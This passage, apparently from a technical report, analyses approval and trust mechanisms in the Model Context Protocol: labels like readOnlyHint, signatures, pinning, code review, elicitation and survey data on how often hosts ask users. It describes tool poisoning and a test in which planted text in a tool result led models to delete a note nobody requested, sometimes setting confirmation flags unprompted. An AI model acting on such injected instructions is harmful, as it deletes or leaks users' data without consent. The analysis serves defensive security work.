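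The employee would still be relying on whoever runs the file server, since the operator decides which tools count as read-only and writes the code that refuses the others. Trusting the operator is reasonable for her own company's server, or for GitHub when the data is already on GitHub. The mode also wouldn't stop the model from reading a contract and passing it to `send_email`.

### What a developer gains from a label

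A server's developer loses little by leaving out annotations, because the tools work the same without them and most hosts ignore a missing warning. In Codex and VS Code, however, users have to approve harmless reads unless the developer sets `readOnlyHint` to true. *The Writes Mode* recommends annotations to developers for this reason, saying that a few minutes' work will save users dozens of prompts per session.

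Developers get no comparable benefit from labelling a tool destructive, because Codex and VS Code ask about an unlabelled deletion tool anyway. If a Codex user has blocked destructive tools, an accurate label makes the tool unavailable. A developer who wants people to use a tool therefore has more reason to call it safe than dangerous. Only a small share of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's data are labelled destructive, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because most of the tools may really be read-only.

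Host developers also face pressure to reduce prompts. Model Context Protocol reports that people who build autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes, while companies adopting MCP want more annotations than the protocol now has.

A directory of servers can change these incentives by accepting only annotated tools. A program like Afsar's can find missing fields in the tool list without calling any tools, but to check that the annotations are accurate, a reviewer has to run the tools or read their code. Even then, the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does after the review without updating its annotations.

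## Can a claim from an untrusted server support enforcement?

A claim from an untrusted server can justify adding a check, but not removing one. Suppose the mail server labels `send_email` as destructive, and the host responds by asking the employee before every call. If the label is false, she loses a few seconds answering an unnecessary question, so the host can act on the label without knowing anything about the mail firm. But if the server falsely labels `send_email` as read-only and the host skips the prompt, an email leaves the company without anyone having seen it. The host therefore needs some reason to believe a label before dropping a check because of it.

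A warning label changes nothing in a host that applies MCP's cautious defaults, but it matters more in a host that normally runs tools without asking the user. Such a host could at least ask when a server describes its own tool as destructive, and this would be safe whether or not the server is trusted. Almost none of the 41 hosts and development kits in the survey do this.

Acting on every warning, though, can let one server's false warnings weaken the check on another server's tools. If the mail server labels all its tools destructive and causes thirty prompts in a morning, the employee may tire of them and start approving prompts without reading them, including those for the file server's `delete_file`.

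Yao and colleagues projected what would happen if hosts asked the user about every tool not labelled safe. For harmless tools in the 25 applications they examined, the share of tool-application pairings that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. An automated filter had flagged these tools as risky, so the figure for simple lookup tools could differ. A host can limit the damage by showing which server is causing the prompts and offering to block it, so that the employee makes one decision instead of thirty.

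### What a label does to the odds

Most developers are presumably honest, so it's tempting to treat even an unknown server's label as weak evidence. Whether it is evidence depends on how often harmful tools carry the label compared with harmless ones. By Bayes' rule:

posterior odds of harm = prior odds of harm × P(label given harmful) / P(label given harmless)

A tool counts as harmful here if running it without approval would do damage. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of tools are harmful and developers label 80% of harmless tools `readOnlyHint: true`. The odds that a tool is harmful are 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111, before seeing its label. If 2% of harmful tools carry the label, seeing it reduces the odds to 0.111 × 0.02 / 0.80, or about 0.003. If all harmful tools carry it, the odds rise to 0.111 × 1 / 0.80, or 0.139.

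For 1,000 tools, of which 100 are harmful, this means:

| Share of harmful tools with the label | Harmful tools with the label | Harmless tools with the label | Odds of harm, given the label | Probability of harm, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 720 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 0.111 | 10% |
| 100% | 100 | 720 | 0.139 | 12.2% |

If 80% of harmful tools have the label, it carries no information, because harmless tools are equally likely to have it. If all harmful tools have it, a labelled tool is slightly more likely than average to be harmful, and the 180 tools without the label are all harmless. A host that skipped prompts for labelled tools would then prompt users only about harmless ones.

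A developer can set the label with one line of code, whatever the tool does. A false label gains a dishonest developer little while most hosts ignore labels, but a lot once hosts skip prompts because of them. So even if researchers found today that only 2% of harmful tools carry the label, the rate could rise as soon as hosts began to rely on it.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful tools come from honest developers, who mislabel 2% of them, and five come from dishonest developers, who mislabel them all. About seven of the 727 labelled tools are then harmful, so the probability that a labelled tool is harmful is just under 1%, and the label still looks like good evidence. But five of the seven come from developers who mean to do damage, and those tools may do far more of it than an honest developer's mislabelled deletion tool.

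The acceptable risk depends on the possible damage. If a prompt would always prevent the harm, skipping it is worthwhile only when the probability of harm times the damage is less than the inconvenience of the prompt. The damage would therefore have to be less than about 360 times the inconvenience with the figures in the top row, and less than about eight times with those in the bottom row. Few people would accept the bottom-row risk for their company's contracts.

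An unknown server's label is useful only if something makes harmful tools less likely to carry it. People have proposed signatures, pinning and independent review for this purpose.

### Signatures and names

A host might begin by establishing who made the claim. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which works as follows:

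1. The tool's provider signs the whole definition with a private key, including the description, the schema, a version number and the permissions the tool requires.
2. The host checks the signature against the provider's public key. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.
3. The user approves the tool, and the host stores the version number and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the definition's content.
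4. If a later definition has a new version number or a different hash, the host asks the user again.

In a variant, an OAuth identity provider issues a signed token that ties the tool to a particular version and set of permissions. The host can then rely on a few identity providers instead of managing a key for every tool provider.

Signatures are a good defence against impersonation. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' scenarios, a malicious server copies the name, description and claimed provider of a well-known document scanner, and the user can't tell the two apart. If tool definitions are signed, the host can detect the copy because it has no valid signature from the real company. But if a mail company signs a definition that falsely labels `send_email` read-only, the signature is still valid. The same limit applies to the signed agent cards of the Agent2Agent protocol, in which agents describe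 their own abilities.

A signature can still make lying riskier. A firm with customers to lose may hesitate to sign a false label, since the signed definition would be evidence against it. In the calculation above, this lowers the share of harmful tools with the label, but only among providers with a reputation to protect, not new ones who have just created a key.

Tool definitions in revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol have no standard field for a signature, so hosts mostly have to rely on names and addresses. Under the protocol, the name a server gives for itself may not be unique and SHOULD NOT be used to tell servers apart.

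Names in a public directory can mislead too. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined four directories that link to servers stored elsewhere, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found 516 listings, about 1% of the total, that a stranger could have taken over because the original owner had deleted or renamed the GitHub account. Someone who chose one of these servers because they recognized its name could have ended up with a stranger's code.

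The host also has to keep track of which server each tool comes from after the servers are connected, because a signature on the right tool doesn't help if the host calls a different one. Li and Gao found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor, an AI code editor, always called the one listed first, even if the model had chosen the other. Their tests date from 2025, and Cursor may have changed since.

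### Pinning a definition

A server that looks honest can change after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. For example, the mail firm might describe `send_email` accurately for a month and then relabel it as read-only. A host can protect against this by pinning the definition, which means storing a hash at approval, checking each new tool list against it, and asking the user for approval again if anything has changed.

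The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools don't require a host to compare a server's old and new tool lists, or to seek fresh approval, when the list changes. Under revision 2026-07-28, the list MAY change over time, and a server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one to subscribed clients. The notice reports only that the list has changed, so the client has to fetch the new list to find out how.

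Many servers change what they advertise. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official registry and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination at least once while keeping the same identifiers. Most of those servers had only reworded their descriptions, but 370 had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

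These figures cover only registry entries. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use its history to check whether a server has quietly changed a label. Kraishan recommends that the registry start keeping versions of tool definitions. Until then, clients could pin each server's host address and a hash of its software package, and alert the user if either changes.

If definitions change as often as registry entries do, asking about every change would again produce too many prompts. A host can reduce the number of prompts by treating changes that tighten a label differently from those that loosen it. If the file server changes `readOnlyHint` from true to false, the host can apply the stricter label immediately. If it changes from false to true, the host can keep the old value until someone approves the new one. Changes to descriptions are harder to sort, because even a small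 rewording can affect what the model does. The host could keep showing the model the approved text until someone has read the new version.

Pinning protects the definition, but not the code behind it. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider later adds code that uploads the user's financial documents. Their proposal would catch this if the change also altered the signed definition. They suggest including a hash of the server's interface with its backend, so that more changes would alter the definition. But a provider can add hidden behaviour without changing any interface, and the old signature and hash would still be valid.

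For software that runs on the user's machine, a hash of the package solves much of this problem because it covers the code. The hash helps only if the host runs that exact package. A common way of launching local servers fetches the latest version each time, so the user may approve one version and run another.

### Independent review

Signing and pinning do not test whether a label is true, so someone other than the server's operator has to check it by reading the code or running the tool.

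*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* shows that reviewers would find many tool descriptions that don't match the code. It used a language model to check each tool, with one prompt for judging whether the description and code matched, another for finding mismatches, and a third step for resolving disagreements. In a test on 400 real tools, 96% of the mismatches this method reported were genuine, and it found 97% of those present. Across 2,214 servers, the method then flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%). Just over a third of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

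Some of the mismatches removed a protection the user would have counted on. A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as asking for explicit approval, but it submitted the order directly. A PDF converter described as working locally uploaded the file to an outside service. Some mismatches may be lies, but developers also forget to update descriptions or describe features they haven't built yet. A host that relied on the description would be wrong in either case. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, the kind most relevant to a read-only label.

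Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for this kind of review. In the same test, the best of four existing scanners flagged 50 of the 197 tools with mismatches. These scanners look for known attacks and coding errors, and a tool can have neither and still do something its description doesn't mention.

Reviewers also need access to the code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry (16.0%) listed a remote address but no package or source repository. Their method works from published definitions alone, and in a trial on 20 servers it identified 94 of 95 tools that could pass planted instructions to a model. However, it relies on those definitions being accurate. It can warn that an accurately described web-search tool returns text from strangers, but it can't detect that the mail firm has mislabelled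 `send_email`.

Even when a remote server's source code is public, an outsider can't easily confirm that the operator is running that code. Testing the live server avoids this problem, but the results soon go out of date because servers disappear and operators can change the code. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared by the next round, three days later.

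Review is most valuable for local software, where the host can pin the package that the reviewer examined. For a remote server, the company has to rely on the operator to keep running what the reviewer saw. A contract or regular audits may justify that reliance, but then the server is no longer untrusted in the relevant sense.

### Descriptions that steer the model

A host's code can act on a false label, but tool descriptions create a further problem because the model reads them. Tool poisoning means writing instructions into a tool's definition to make the model do something the user didn't ask for. It is a form of prompt injection in which the text arrives with the tool list, before the model has opened any document. Bhatt and colleagues instead use the term for impersonation.

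A poisoned tool can do harm without being run. The host usually gives the model the definitions from all connected servers together, so text from a mail server can influence how the model uses a file server's tools. Refusing every call to the mail server's tools would not remove that influence. The host would have to withhold the poisoned description from the model or replace it with one written by a trusted party.

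The host's developer can decide in advance how to handle a label such as `destructiveHint: true` because it has one meaning. The host can't sort tool descriptions this way, because a sentence that looks like a warning might also steer the model towards another tool. Revision 2026-07-28's rule that clients MUST treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted doesn't solve this problem, since a description is useful only if the model takes some notice of it.

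In 2025 Li and Gao tested misleading definitions in four hosts, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model complied in between zero and five of five runs, depending on the host, the model and the type of attack. In some cases Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions even after identifying them as abnormal in its displayed reasoning. Newer models may resist better, but a host that relies on this resistance has only the protection its connected model provides.

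Poisoning seems to be rare in public directories, though the evidence is patchy. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 registry servers for known forms of poisoning and found none, which would put the rate of overt poisoning below about 0.03%. But the scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so the result covers fewer than 14,353 servers. Kraishan also acknowledges that the scan would miss disguised instructions. Li and Gao examined descriptions in four directories, which listed 52,539 servers in total, and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions.

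Low prevalence is less reassuring for a company that an attacker has targeted than for someone who picks a server at random, because the attacker needs only one convincing server.

### Hint or contract?

Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. Supporters of a label that is useful only when true are asking for a contract, which the maintainers say belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime environment.

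The post applies this test to proposed fields. Applied to the existing ones, it gives different answers depending on the value and on what the host does with it:

| Label | What the host does | What happens if the label is false | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `destructiveHint: true` | Asks first | An unnecessary prompt | Hint |
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Skips the prompt | A change nobody approved | Contract |
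| `idempotentHint: true` | Retries after a failure | The action may happen twice | Contract |
| `openWorldHint: true` | Checks the output for planted text | An unnecessary check | Hint |
| `openWorldHint: false` | Skips that check | Planted text may reach the model | Contract |

The post gives skipping a confirmation prompt as an example of what `readOnlyHint` is for. The maintainers write that a host can't act on the field when it comes from an untrusted server, because skipping a prompt makes sense only if the host believes the label. A host that trusts the server relies on its reasons for that trust rather than on the contract. If the server is untrusted, something else has to prevent the damage, such as a sandbox or a credential without write permission.

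The best argument for hints is that a host doesn't have to rely on them alone. A company can run a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to decide how to handle each call. The post's example rules include requiring approval for destructive tools and blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. The maintainers argue that the hints needn't be perfectly trustworthy if the engine compares them with other signals. For example, the company might have its own record that the mail server belongs to an outside firm. If the server then sent `openWorldHint: false`, the engine could ignore the hint and block the call.

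Combining the label with other signals works to the extent that those signals don't come from the server. In the earlier illustrative case, every harmful tool carries a read-only label. If a reviewer passes 95% of harmless tools but only 10% of harmful ones, the odds of harm for a tool with both the label and a pass fall from 0.139 to about 0.015. A pass alone would lower them to about 0.012, so the label contributes nothing. Adding the server's description or published profile wouldn't help either, because a dishonest operator can make all three agree.

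*Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a policy gate that puts these signals in order. It sorts tools into classes from R0 to R4. Explicit records in the gate's own registry take precedence, and annotations count only if they come from a trusted source. A tool with neither goes into R4, the worst class. For tools without a record, the running example would come out like this:

| Tool | Does the company trust the server's labels? | Class | What the gate does |
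|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Yes | R0 | Leaves the host's existing permissions in force |
| `delete_file` | Yes | R3 | Asks the user |
| `send_email` | No | R4 | Asks the user |

The mail firm can't get more lenient treatment by changing its labels, because the gate doesn't use them. Even a trusted read-only label doesn't approve a call by default. The gate simply adds no prompt of its own, so a host that already asks before opening files will still ask. An administrator can configure the gate to allow the lower classes outright, and a trusted label could then be enough to approve a call.

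The mapping has a weakness in that it puts any trusted read-only tool in R0, even a web search, which sends the search terms to an outside company. A company whose search terms might be confidential would have to add a record that puts the search tool in a higher class.

Administrators can also lower a tool's class if they have evidence that doesn't depend on the server's claims. For `delete_file`, the company could save a copy of each file before deletion. *Can You Undo It?* requires confirmation that the copy exists before the call goes ahead, and if the copy fails, the tool returns to its original class. With the copies confirmed, the assistant could delete old drafts without a prompt from the gate for each one. Saving a copy can't lower the class of `send_email`, because a copy doesn't undo the disclosure of an emailed contract.

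## Does the specification ensure that a person is asked?

The policy gate protects company files by asking the employee about risky calls, and most of the other safeguards described so far also end by asking her. Revision 2026-07-28 of MCP recommends that hosts ask, but a host that doesn't can still exchange valid messages with every server.

### The consent text

The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools recommend that a person be asked. The central rule is that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, indicate visibly when one runs, and present confirmation prompts "for operations". Under a separate, narrower list of security duties, clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm "sensitive operations" and show them a tool's inputs before calling the server.

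The maintainers don't define "sensitive", so one developer may have the host ask the user about every call and another only about payments. They also state that the protocol doesn't mandate a particular way of interacting with the user. A host that lists calls as they run, with a stop button beside them, arguably gives the employee the ability to deny them, but the employee is unlikely to press the button in time to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

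Showing a tool's inputs matters as much as asking for approval. If a prompt shows only `delete_file`, the employee can't tell whether the model has picked an old draft or a signed contract.

The overview for revision 2025-11-25 adds that users should understand what each tool does before authorizing its use. But this principle and the overview's demand for consent are both written in lower case, and the overview acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce them. It says implementers should instead build robust consent flows into their applications.

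Changing SHOULD to MUST would not let servers enforce the rule, because a `tools/call` message looks the same whether or not the host has asked anyone. A stronger word could still help, for example by giving a company grounds to reject a host that never asks.

### How a server can ask

A server's developer who doesn't want to depend on the host's own prompt can have the server put a question to the user through elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines the questions, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) defines the messages that carry them. For `delete_file`, the exchange works like this:

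1. The client sends the `tools/call` request. Its metadata declares which kinds of elicitation the host supports.
2. The file server leaves the file alone for now and returns a result marked `input_required`, which contains its question. The result may also contain a `requestState`, a string in which the server records whatever it needs to resume the task. This ends the first request.
3. The host shows the employee the question and makes clear which server is asking. She can accept, decline, or cancel by closing the dialog.
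4. The client sends the call again under a new request number, with her answer and an exact copy of the `requestState`.
5. The server checks what it has received, and then deletes the file, refuses, or asks again.

The result in step 2 might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
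        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Delete /contracts/draft-3.docx?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(protected string)"
}
```

Under revision 2026-07-28, Model Context Protocol doesn't let servers initiate requests, so a server can ask a question only in response to a call. By the time the mail server asks whether to send an email, the mail firm already has the text. Only a prompt from the host before the call can keep the text from the firm.

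According to the Agentic AI Foundation, many earlier implementations held a connection open and kept the paused task in memory while a person decided. Now the server can finish its response and remove the task from memory, because the client returns the `requestState` later. But a malicious client could alter that string before returning it. Servers MUST treat it as input from an attacker, and MUST protect it against tampering if it affects authorization, access to data or business logic. They SHOULD also tie it to the user, a short time limit and the original request, so that an answer about one file can't authorize the deletion of another.

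### Forms and web pages

The example uses form mode, in which the host displays a form with text fields, number fields, yes-or-no boxes or lists of choices. Clients MUST let the user review and change her answers before sending them. However, a server can supply default values, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in. A confirmation box could appear already ticked, and an employee who pressed "Submit" without reading would approve the deletion.

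In form mode the answer passes through the host, so the server has to rely on the host to get it from a person. *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, part of Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Ruby library, has a sample program that accepts the server's question and fills in the name "Alice" without involving anyone. The sample shows developers how to write the code and isn't evidence that real hosts do this, but a server couldn't distinguish such a reply from one that the employee had typed.

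In URL mode, the server supplies a web address instead of a form. The host MUST show the full address, get the user's consent before opening it, and open it so that neither the host nor the model can read the page. Servers MUST use this mode for passwords, API keys and payment credentials.

An "accept" reply in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server receives what she does there through the page itself. The company's file server could therefore put its approval button on an internal page behind the employee's login, and wouldn't have to rely on the host to report her answer. This advantage would disappear if the assistant could also operate her logged-in browser. The server MUST verify who opens the page, or an attacker could start a request and trick a colleague into completing it.

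### When the host can't relay the question

Elicitation is optional for hosts, and a server MUST NOT send a kind of question that the host hasn't declared support for. Yao and colleagues write that the specification leaves open whether the server should then proceed or refuse.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to return error -32021, listing the missing capability, if processing a request requires a capability that the client hasn't declared. So a file server that requires confirmation before deleting must refuse if the client hasn't declared the capability needed to get it. But the server's developer decides whether confirmation is required or just desirable, and in the second case can let the deletion run without it. Engineers call refusing "failing closed" and proceeding without the check "failing open".

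Yao and colleagues found that some developers had chosen to fail open. By default, the confirmation rules in a server for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, let a call proceed when the host can't relay a question. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect hosts to ask about destructive calls.

That expectation is often wrong, and a server cannot check it. If the file server always asks, the employee may have to approve the same deletion twice, but if it never asks, it may delete the file without anyone's approval.

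Yao and colleagues suggest a new capability that would let a host declare that it obtains human approval. Servers could then refuse only when no person had been asked. The declaration would be unverified, but a server that accepts answers to forms already depends on the host's honesty in the same way.

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) allows a server to support both current and older clients, using a revision agreed with each older client. Revision 2025-06-18 introduced elicitation, so clients using earlier revisions have no standard way to relay a question to the user. A developer who requires confirmation must either reject those clients or reach the user another way.

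### How often servers ask

To find out how often servers ask in practice, Yao and colleagues started with the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry. They narrowed these to 17,554 public, active repositories written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, then took the 200 most popular by GitHub stars and 800 others at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in this sample and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. They set aside 100 flagged tools that they had used to develop the program and selected 366 of the rest for closer study.

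Two language models from different companies then read the code for each tool independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. They judged 269 tools to be destructive, meaning that some call could do something hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending a message, moving money or running arbitrary commands. The models also assigned each tool to one of five tiers. Applied to `delete_file`, the tiers and their estimated shares are:

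| Tier | What the server does when it receives the call | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Deletes the file, having published no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Deletes the file, having published a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | Deletes the file once the model supplies a confirmation | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise deletes the file | 0.2% |
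| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools, those in T0 and T1, therefore have no server-side confirmation step (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain because a few repositories have a large effect on it.

The tools in T2 typically refuse the first call and tell the model to repeat it with an argument such as `confirm=true`. This may make the model reconsider, but no person has to see the call. T2 also includes tools that ask the user when possible and otherwise rely on such an argument.

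These estimates include a correction for tools the rule-based program missed. Yao and colleagues had the two models list every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. All the missed tools were in T0, T1 or T2, so counting only the flagged tools would have made servers look more careful than they are.

The tier labels seem reliable. Two people checked 60 tools without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with the models on the tier for 58 of them. The models were less accurate at deciding what counts as destructive. Yao and colleagues estimate that the checkers' stricter judgments would remove about 12% of the tools in the original count.

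Elicitation doesn't guarantee that a person answers, even among the few servers that use it. In the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools used elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host didn't support elicitation, 38 of them refused to run, 30 went ahead, and 100 accepted a confirmation from the model instead, so more than three-quarters could run without a human answer.

### How often hosts ask

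Because so few servers prompt the user, the host's prompt is usually the only one the employee could see. Of the 41 open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, 25 are applications and 16 are SDKs for building agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host's source code handles an ordinary tool call under default settings. A second agent, from a different vendor, repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

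By default, 32 of the 41 SDKs and applications had no approval step. These were all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and Open WebUI. Seven applications asked before ordinary calls. Of the other two, Codex CLI used the annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code used a language model to classify the call.

The SDK result needs careful reading because other developers decide what goes into the finished application. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a point where the developer can insert a check. A developer using one of these can make the application ask a person before every call, but has to know that the SDK won't do this automatically.

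Few hosts make up for a missing approval prompt by relaying servers' questions to the user. Of the 32 hosts without a prompt, only six show these questions, called elicitation requests, by default. Of the seven hosts that do prompt, only VS Code also relays elicitation requests.

Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether a person would have to approve the call. In 60.7% of the pairings with the 25 applications, no approval was required. The host prompted the user in 31.9%, and the server did so in only 2.9%, through elicitation or a separate channel such as a web page. In the rest, the call was refused or went to Qwen Code's classifier.

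The 60.7% figure depends heavily on which applications are in the sample. Yao and colleagues chose popular open-source projects rather than a random sample. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share fell to 47.5%, almost exactly what it would be if all seven always asked by default. For these seven, however, they relied on documentation and could not check the code.

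Each application also counts equally, however many people use it. If most people use the applications that prompt, both figures understate how well the typical user is protected. Protection also depends on settings, since users can switch prompts on in some hosts and choose "always allow" in others.

### What models did when nobody asked

A missing approval step matters only if the model makes a bad tool call. To test how reliable the model was, Yao and colleagues ran a harmless test server with tools for listing and deleting notes. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete a particular one. The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete a second note, which the user hadn't mentioned.

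They tested five low-cost models in four SDKs, none of which asked for approval by default. They worded the instruction four ways and ran each wording five times in every setting. In one version of the server, the deletion tool had only a destructive label. In another, the tool also required the model to set a confirmation flag, and the planted text sometimes told the model to set the flag and sometimes didn't mention it.

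The table gives the number of runs in which the agent deleted the second note:

| Model | Label only (of 80) | Flag, not mentioned in planted text (of 80) | Flag, mentioned in planted text (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

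The first four models deleted the note in 479 of their 960 runs. The number of deletions varied little by SDK, from 105 to 126 in each, but it varied widely by model, from none to almost every run. On the server with only a label, every deletion that a model attempted succeeded, so the label did not block any calls.

With the confirmation flag, Mistral Small deleted the note 17 times instead of 43. But when the planted text mentioned the flag, the number went back up to 41. An attacker who knows how a server works can apparently remove most of the benefit of a confirmation that the model controls.

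DeepSeek's result of no deletions in 240 runs is encouraging but limited. If the runs were independent, the true rate would be below about 1.25% with 95% confidence. They weren't independent, because they reused four wordings, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. When the user had requested a deletion, DeepSeek set the confirmation flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user.

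More expensive models may do better than these five, and one of the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. But a host's developer often can't know which model a user will connect. An approval step holds the call no matter which model made it. In separate runs with an ordinary request, Crush and the interactive version of Codex showed a dialog before anything reached the server, and cancelling it prevented the deletion.

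### Which change would help most?

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their behaviour. The figures below are for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the rule-based program flagged but the models classified as harmless.

| Change | Destructive pairings that run unapproved | Destructive pairings that the server refuses | Harmless pairings in which the user has to answer a prompt |
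|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool requires a human answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Even if every host supported elicitation, it would help little, because only a small minority of destructive tools send a question for the host to relay to the user.

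A prompt in every host works much better because it doesn't depend on thousands of server developers adding a confirmation step. In the remaining 5.4% of pairings, a label removes the prompt. Hosts could reduce this share by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, but users would then see more prompts.

These calculations assume honest servers. A host would still have to ignore labels from servers it doesn't trust.

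The last change in the table would stop every unapproved call, but it would also make many tools unusable, because most hosts don't relay elicitation and the server would refuse the call. Across all 41 hosts, 14.4% of pairings would end with the server refusing a call that the user had just approved in the host's own prompt. If all hosts began relaying elicitation at the same time, those refusals would disappear, but both hosts and servers would have to change, and some users would have to answer twice.

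### A broader count of applications

A much larger study found a similar shortage of approval steps. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers 1,723 MCP applications from GitHub, all with at least 10 stars. The researchers could determine whether there was an approval step in 1,714 of them, and 638 of those (37.2%) had one.

This is close to the result for the 25 popular applications, eight of which (32%) have a prompt governed by fixed rules. But the two studies measured different things. Majeed and colleagues gave a language model up to 20 relevant files from each project and had it look for code that blocks a tool call until the user responds. An application could qualify even if the feature was off by default. Yao and colleagues followed an ordinary call through a fresh installation, so a feature that was off by default didn't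 count.

The desktop assistant 5ire shows the difference. Majeed and colleagues cite it as an application that asks before each tool call and lets the user answer always, never or just this once. Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. Both could be right if the user has to turn the feature on, or 5ire's developers may have changed it between the versions the two teams examined.

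The populations also differ. Only 68.7% of the applications in the larger study are assistants for end users. Most of the others are tools for developers, and 9.7% are infrastructure that manages or relays connections to servers, where an approval dialog might not make sense. So the share of assistants with an approval step could be higher or lower than 37.2%.

Majeed and colleagues also found that 77.2% of the applications let users enable or disable particular servers or tools in advance. The employee could use this control to switch off `delete_file`, but once she had enabled it, the model could use it on any file the server allowed. About 20% of the applications had neither this control nor an approval step, so the model could run any available tool.

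### Do people read the prompts?

An approval step prevents a mistake only if the person notices the mistake. Neither study tested whether people do, because both looked for approval steps in code and did not observe how people respond to them.

Yao and colleagues cite a 2013 field study of browser security warnings, by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, as evidence of the drawbacks of frequent prompts. The study is old and covers a different setting. A browser warns users when it has detected a possible problem, whereas an MCP host may ask for approval dozens of times a day during ordinary work. People could well pay less attention to the host's prompts, but the browser study can't show how much less.

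The figures for the 25 applications show how much attention people would have to lose for extra prompts to be counterproductive. The host or the server now asks the user in about 35% of the destructive pairings. If every host prompted unless a label marked the tool as safe, the user would be asked in about 94%. If each pairing is equally likely to produce a bad call, this change would catch fewer bad calls only if people became less than 37% as likely to notice one when asked (35 divided by 94). Someone who now notices 80% of the bad calls they are asked about would have to fall below about 30%.

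A fall of that size is possible, but some users would face a much larger increase in prompts than others. The average for harmless tools combines applications that already prompt for nearly everything with others that prompt for almost nothing. Zed users, who now see a prompt before every call, would see fewer under the new rule. Cline users would go from almost no prompts to one for most of the tools in this group.

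Servers can also add to the load. Under revision 2026-07-28, a server MAY answer the repeated call with another question, and keep asking until it has what it needs. MCP's Ruby, Python and TypeScript libraries stop after 10 rounds by default, so one call can still produce a long series of dialogs.

A tired user may also choose "always allow" where the host offers it. If the employee did this for `delete_file` while clearing out old drafts, the host would no longer prompt her before running that tool. An instruction planted in the next supplier's draft could then cause a signed contract to be deleted without her approval, even though she had read every earlier approval prompt.

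## Does the action that runs match the one that was approved?

Suppose the host does ask the employee for approval. She wants to send a contract draft to the company's lawyer, so the host shows her a `send_email` call addressed to `lawyer@firm.example`, and she approves it. Her approval shouldn't allow an email to a different address, different text to the lawyer, or a second copy of the email.

If the host records only that she approved `send_email`, any later call to that tool matches the record. Even without an attacker, the call that runs may differ from the one she read, because a host might pause the model while she decides and then have it output the call again. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that several agent frameworks let the arguments change between approval and execution.

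### Tying an approval to one call

To prevent this, the host can record everything the approval covers:

```json
{
  "server": "https://mail.example/mcp",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
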